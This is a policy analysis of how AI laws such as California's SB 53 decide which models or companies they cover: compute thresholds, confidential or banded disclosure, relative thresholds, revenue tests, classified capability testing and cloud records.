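California published proposals in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, before the Department of Technology's first recommendations were due. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report in consultation with outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, dates the report to 16 November. Governor Newsom announced it two days later. The Department of Technology is part of the Government Operations Agency, so its recommendations may be similar.

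McCandlish said the report found that the 10^26 threshold kept incidents such as the Hugging Face attack out of the law's scope. Published summaries do not confirm this. The compute figure appears in neither the main proposals in the California governor's announcement nor the longer list from CalMatters. The state's own explanation seems to have been about the seriousness of the attack.

SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, whatever the model's size, and the Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would therefore not have been enough to make OpenAI report the attack. McCandlish could still be right that the compute threshold was another obstacle, particularly if the models involved were trained with less than 10^26 operations.

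Between July and September 2025, legislators narrowed both the models and the kinds of incident that SB 53 covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July draft would have required a developer with one model above 10^26 operations to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, whatever their size. Loss of control would have counted if it damaged property or financial interests, even if nobody was hurt. An attack on another company's systems might well have qualified. Restoring the earlier coverage would take two changes, one to the models covered and one to the incidents.

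The November report also proposes widening the law to include baseline standards, mandatory checks by licensed independent organisations, and a power for the state to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Its proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters.

Accounts differ on which companies these duties would cover. The Governor of California's announcement refers to standards that "all AI companies must follow". UA.News describes requirements for major developers of advanced models, and CalMatters says "developers of large AI systems" would have to show that a model can be shut down. A start-up with a small specialised model would fall under the first description but probably not the other two. The narrower descriptions fit better with the report's focus on catastrophic risk, but a bill would need an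 exact definition.

California's June 2025 report on frontier AI recommended looking beyond size to evaluations of a model's risk and its "downstream footprint", according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). In November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment still listed which companies to cover among the early choices that would shape California's approach for years.

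The November proposals would give the state more evidence for future revisions. The licensed organisations would send regulators unredacted findings, which could include training totals, though probably only for companies the law already covers.

CalMatters also reports a proposal to make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which is a different quantity from training compute. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^26 to run AI agents that write code and design experiments. The company would have to disclose the agents' computing but could keep secret the training total, which determines whether the model is above the threshold.

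None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December, less than four weeks before the Department of Technology's deadline. In a statement, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers but did not mention the 10^26 threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, had just won a seat in Congress, so another California legislator would have to take up any change to the threshold.

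## Regulatory triggers that need less public information

When California's legislature revisits SB 53, it could keep the compute threshold and change only who reports training totals and to whom, or it could replace compute with a different trigger. The options differ mainly in who needs what information for the rule to work.

| Approach | Developer must know | Regulator must know | What the public sees |
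|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential compute reports | Its own total | Totals from every covered developer | Nothing, unless officials publish a summary |
| Public disclosure of compute | Its own total | Whether the published figure is accurate | A total or a band for each model |
| Relative threshold | Its own total and the current line | The largest run in the industry | The current line |
| Company revenue or research spending | Its own accounts | The company's accounts | Revenue, if the company publishes accounts |
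| Capability tests and designation | How its model performs | Test results, which require access to the model | Whatever officials or the developer release |
| Cloud and chip records | Nothing new | Chip hours from every provider the developer used | Nothing |

### Confidential reports to government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 is the main American precedent for confidential reporting. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and large computing clusters. Heim and Koessler describe the cluster threshold as a separate kind of compute threshold because it measures capacity per second. An official with both reports could compare a company's hardware with the training runs it declared.

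In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly. Companies would have had to tell the department about training runs above 10^26 operations and about large clusters, including any they planned for the next six months. The department had run a pilot survey earlier that year. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

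The survey answers are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any company reported a run above the threshold. Officials may have come close to learning of one before its release. About a month after the order was revoked, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with well over 10^26 operations. xAI was presumably training it while the order was in force, and the order covered training in progress.

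Confidential reports inform the officials who receive them, but not the legislators who set the threshold or the critics who want to check it. In California, for example, the Department of Technology collected comments on the definition of a frontier model through an online form until 1 June 2026. The department told people in the form's instructions, on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, to leave out confidential or proprietary information, and said in the privacy notice that it might publish all responses under the sender's name. A developer that treats its training totals as a trade secret could not have submitted them through the form.

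Officials can partly solve this problem by publishing summaries. According to the California Legislature's summary, an early version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certification reports and release summarised findings. A similar summary of compute reports might show that nine models from four companies had passed 10^26 operations and three of those had passed 10^27. A legislator could use those counts to choose a threshold without seeing any company's total. Summaries protect companies less well when they cover only a few. If two companies were above the threshold, each could subtract its own models from the count and learn how many the other had.

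A reporting duty also needs a secure legal basis. The duty under the executive order ended when the next president took office, whereas a statutory duty would continue until the legislature repealed it.

### Public disclosure, exact or in bands

A legislature could instead require developers to publish the exact training compute of each model they release. Outsiders could then count the models above any proposed threshold and test claims like Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models. The totals would be comparable only if the law also specified how to count compute.

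Developers mainly object that publishing the figures would help competitors. A rival that knows a model's training compute and benchmark scores can work out how efficiently the developer trains, and so how much it could gain by copying the developer's methods.

A slide attributed to Anthropic's November 2026 investor presentation shows how a company can advertise its efficiency without publishing the figures behind it. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026), the slide plots the company's gains in pre-training efficiency from July 2024 to October 2026 on a logarithmic scale, but the vertical axis has no numbers. A footnote calls the points approximate and purely illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee called it routine legal wording. Infobae adds that one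 website could not independently confirm where the slide came from.

Bands would reveal much less than exact totals. A developer might have to state only whether a model used less than 10^25 operations, between 10^25 and 10^26, between 10^26 and 10^27, or more. This would show whether the model exceeds the European and American thresholds. Congress could also count how many existing models a federal threshold of 10^25 would add to those above 10^26, since these would be the models in the second band. Bands would not help a lawmaker considering a threshold of 3 × 10^25, because that figure falls inside the second band.

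Publishing a band would probably do developers little competitive harm for most models. Epoch AI's most reliable estimates are uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, a range about as wide as one of these bands. Rivals would therefore learn roughly what they can already get from a good outside estimate, though with more certainty and for more models.

Disclosure would hurt the developer more if the band was a surprise. If a leading model turned out to have used less than 10^25 operations, competitors would learn that a method requiring much less compute existed and might start looking for it. Delaying disclosure by a year would protect most of the developer's lead. California's yearly review could still use the delayed figures, although they would miss the newest models. McCandlish's statement about the 2026 Claude models suggests that at least one developer can accept a rough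 form of this disclosure.

Developers with compute totals near the edge of a band would still have a reason to choose the counting method that puts them in the lower band, so a regulator would need access to their records.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* voluntarily reports how the company allocates its computing, and the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measures. This company-wide breakdown helps in judging the pace of research, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is above or below a threshold.

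### Thresholds relative to the largest run

Fixed thresholds go out of date. Anthropic called 10^26 an "acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and by June 2026 it was proposing a tenth of that figure for federal law. A relative threshold is a fraction of the largest training run so far, such as a tenth, so it rises as training runs get larger and doesn't need repeated amendments. Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected" threshold, and in their forecast the number of models it covers each year stays nearly constant.

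The drawback of a relative threshold is that a developer needs to know the size of the largest training run, which may be a competitor's secret, as well as its own total. An absolute threshold requires only the developer's own total.

Suppose the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 operations, which sets the threshold at 5 × 10^25. A company has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, so it writes a risk framework and hires evaluators. It then emerges that a competitor had already trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations without announcing it.

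| | Largest run believed to be 5 × 10^26 | Largest run actually 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative line, at a tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Company's model, at 9 × 10^25, under the relative line | Covered | Not covered |
| Same model under an absolute threshold of 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |

Suppose a legal threshold is set relative to frontier training compute, and the disclosure of a competitor's secret training figure raises it tenfold. A company that thought it was covered then learns that the law never applied to it. Under an absolute threshold, the competitor's figure would not affect whether the law covers the company.

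An error of this size is quite possible. To forecast the largest run, Kumar and Manning had to assume the largest model's share of the compute used for all models released that year. In their data, GPT-3 took 46% of the total for 2020 and Google's Minerva took 15% of the total for 2022. When they tested their method on past years, they let the share vary between 5% and 50%. Someone who knew the industry's total exactly, but not how developers had divided it, could still be wrong about the largest run by a factor of ten.

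Developers would also have an incentive to keep record training runs secret. Disclosing such a run would raise the threshold and free smaller competitors from duties the lawmaker had not meant for them.

A regulator with confidential reports could fix most of this by calculating the threshold itself and announcing it once a year. The Commission already has the power to collect the totals it would need. An exact threshold would reveal the size of the largest run, since anyone could multiply it by ten. To avoid this, the regulator could round the threshold to the nearest of a few set values, such as 3 × 10^25 or 10^26. Setting it a year in advance would let companies plan. This matters in California, where the Department of Technology has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply.

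Even with better information, a relative threshold would have a second problem, because it rises as developers train larger models but the models that fall below it do not become safer. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help an amateur build a weapon, it can still do so after the largest run reaches 10^28. A relative threshold is therefore better suited to rules meant to give early notice of new capabilities than to rules against a fixed level of danger.

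Lawmakers could also use effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better training methods. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Infobae reports, from a transcript of Anthropic's video for investors, that co-founder Tom Brown said a compute multiplier of 4 means the company can train the same model with a quarter of the compute. With that multiplier, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26 in effective compute and would pass the American threshold. But the regulator would need each developer's total compute and its multiplier, which is missing from the slide's axis.

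### Company size instead of model size

An entity-based trigger applies to a company because of its revenue or spending. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with spending on AI research and development as one possible test. They wrote that the risks come from what a large developer does as a whole, including its security and its internal use of unreleased systems, and that a rule tied to single models misses some of those risks.

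A test based on a company's finances would use information that already exists. Companies keep accounts, which auditors check and tax authorities can demand, and listed companies publish theirs. A regulator wouldn't have to ask how many tokens a model was trained on or whether discarded samples count.

SB 53's $500 million revenue test does not remove the need for compute figures, because it applies only to companies that have already passed the compute test. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law if its largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations. The law could do without compute figures only if the revenue test replaced the compute test.

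A revenue test alone would also cover banks and supermarket chains, so the law would need a second condition, such as that the company develops general-purpose AI models. That condition is easy to check for models a company sells, but harder to check for models it uses only internally.

Small developers with capable models are harder to cover. A revenue test would not cover a laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors but has no product, though a research-spending test probably would. Neither test would cover a team that spent $50 million and found a much more efficient way to train models.

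Revenue tests also lag behind fast-growing companies. California's test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer that earned $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 would not face the heavier duties until January 2029, even if its 2028 models were dangerous. A spending test based on the company's current budget would apply sooner, but the company's accounts may not separate work on frontier models from other research. An auditor would then have to decide which salaries and chips belonged to frontier work, just as an engineer has to decide which operations count as training.

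Supporters can reply that missing a few small companies is worth it to spare hundreds of harmless ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has defended exemptions on these grounds. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that many of the rules his company had favoured exempted developers with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to cutting-edge models.

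California applies its heavier duties only to companies that pass both a compute test and a spending test. A law that covered companies passing either test would miss fewer of them. It would cover the efficient company with $50 billion in revenue because of its spending, and a start-up with a very large training run because of its compute. Only developers below both thresholds would be exempt, and the regulator would need compute figures only for companies below the spending threshold. The drawback is that the law would cover more companies, which Sacks objects to.

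### Capability tests and official designation

A law can also let officials choose the models it covers. In the EU, the Commission may designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Training compute is another criterion, but the Commission may estimate it from the cost, length or energy use of training. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

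The Commission could therefore designate a model based on tests and user numbers, without an exact compute figure. According to Heim and Koessler, an early draft of a Chinese AI law similarly made training compute one of several criteria for "critical AI".

The US government went further in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order that contains no compute figure. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

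The clearest advantage over a compute threshold is that officials can observe the capability they are worried about. They don't have to trust the developer's compute calculations, and an efficient model isn't exempt just because its training used few operations. But the order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

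Participation is also voluntary. The order expressly rules out using this part of it to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models, and developers choose whether to ask the government for a determination. The NSA therefore has no power under the order to test a model that its developer withholds. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model.

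A classified threshold makes it hard for developers to plan. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, a note by the law firm Linklaters, warns that companies may not know the threshold until the government has made a determination. Other governments can't copy it. California's Department of Technology has to take similar federal thresholds into account in its recommendations, but it can't compare its own definition with a classified one.

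De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that officials keep their detailed tests classified but publish a compute or capability screen, updated over time, so that developers know whether to expect a review. She points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that triggered controls but kept its assessment methods secret. If the published screen used compute, a developer would again need to know only its own total.

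The order also gives the NSA director a large role in both setting and applying the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside body has the authority to catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while government agencies make the final decision. These centres already do classified work, and AI companies do not fund them. Their involvement would make the tests more accurate without revealing anything to the public.

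Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. Its columnist thinks the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of new cyber capabilities, and that it makes sense to keep that knowledge private. This is a reasonable argument for hiding test questions and results, but a less convincing one for hiding which models need testing, because a company that doesn't know it is covered can't prepare.

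Any capability test, public or secret, also requires a working model. By the time one exists, the company has paid for training and may already be using the model internally. Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users to identify widely used models, but that number is available only after release.

Without an easy-to-apply first filter, the regulator would have to test every new model or rely on developers to say which ones were dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024, after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, that compute thresholds were the best available way to reduce the burden of AI regulation. The argument is weaker if some leading models now use less compute than older, less capable ones. Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold and making the first test short. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a week of automated tests would be a much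 lighter burden than a full audit.

### Records from cloud providers and chips

Cloud and chip records are mainly a way to check a compute threshold. A cloud provider's records of how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than at proving that it is above. An Nvidia H100 running at its full rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic would need about 14 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer that used fewer H100-hours than that, and no other chips, can't have passed the threshold. A developer that used 50 million hours might or might not have passed it, because the answer depends on the number format and the utilisation, which the provider's bill doesn't necessarily show. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours in 16-bit arithmetic and about 35 million in 8-bit.

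The bill may not show what the chips were used for, either. Willison (2026) describes a video for investors in which Anthropic says it trains Claude and serves it to customers on four kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A regulator would have to separate the hours spent on training from those spent serving customers, then convert the training hours for each kind of chip into operations.

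Spreading work across providers creates another gap. Suppose a developer uses 60 million H100-hours from one cloud company for pre-training, 30 million from a second for reinforcement learning and 10 million from a third for synthetic data. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the largest share is 8.5 × 10^25 operations, so no provider sees a total above 10^26. The three shares total 1.4 × 10^26, but only the developer, or a regulator with records from all three providers, could add them up.

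SB 1047 would have involved cloud companies in enforcement. The version that the California Legislature summarised required operators of large computing clusters to adopt written procedures for customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, including assessing how a prospective customer intended to use it. The Attorney General could have sought civil penalties from operators that did not adopt them. These checks would have alerted an operator to a large customer, but an operator that saw only part of a training run could still have missed it.

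Checks on cloud customers don't cover developers that own their data centres. A regulator could instead compare these developers' chip purchases and electricity use with the training runs they declare. This can reveal impossible claims, such as a run too large for the developer's chips to have completed in the time. But it can't show that a developer with enough chips for a run of 10^27 operations actually trained a model that large. An inspector would need the developer's own training logs to establish that.
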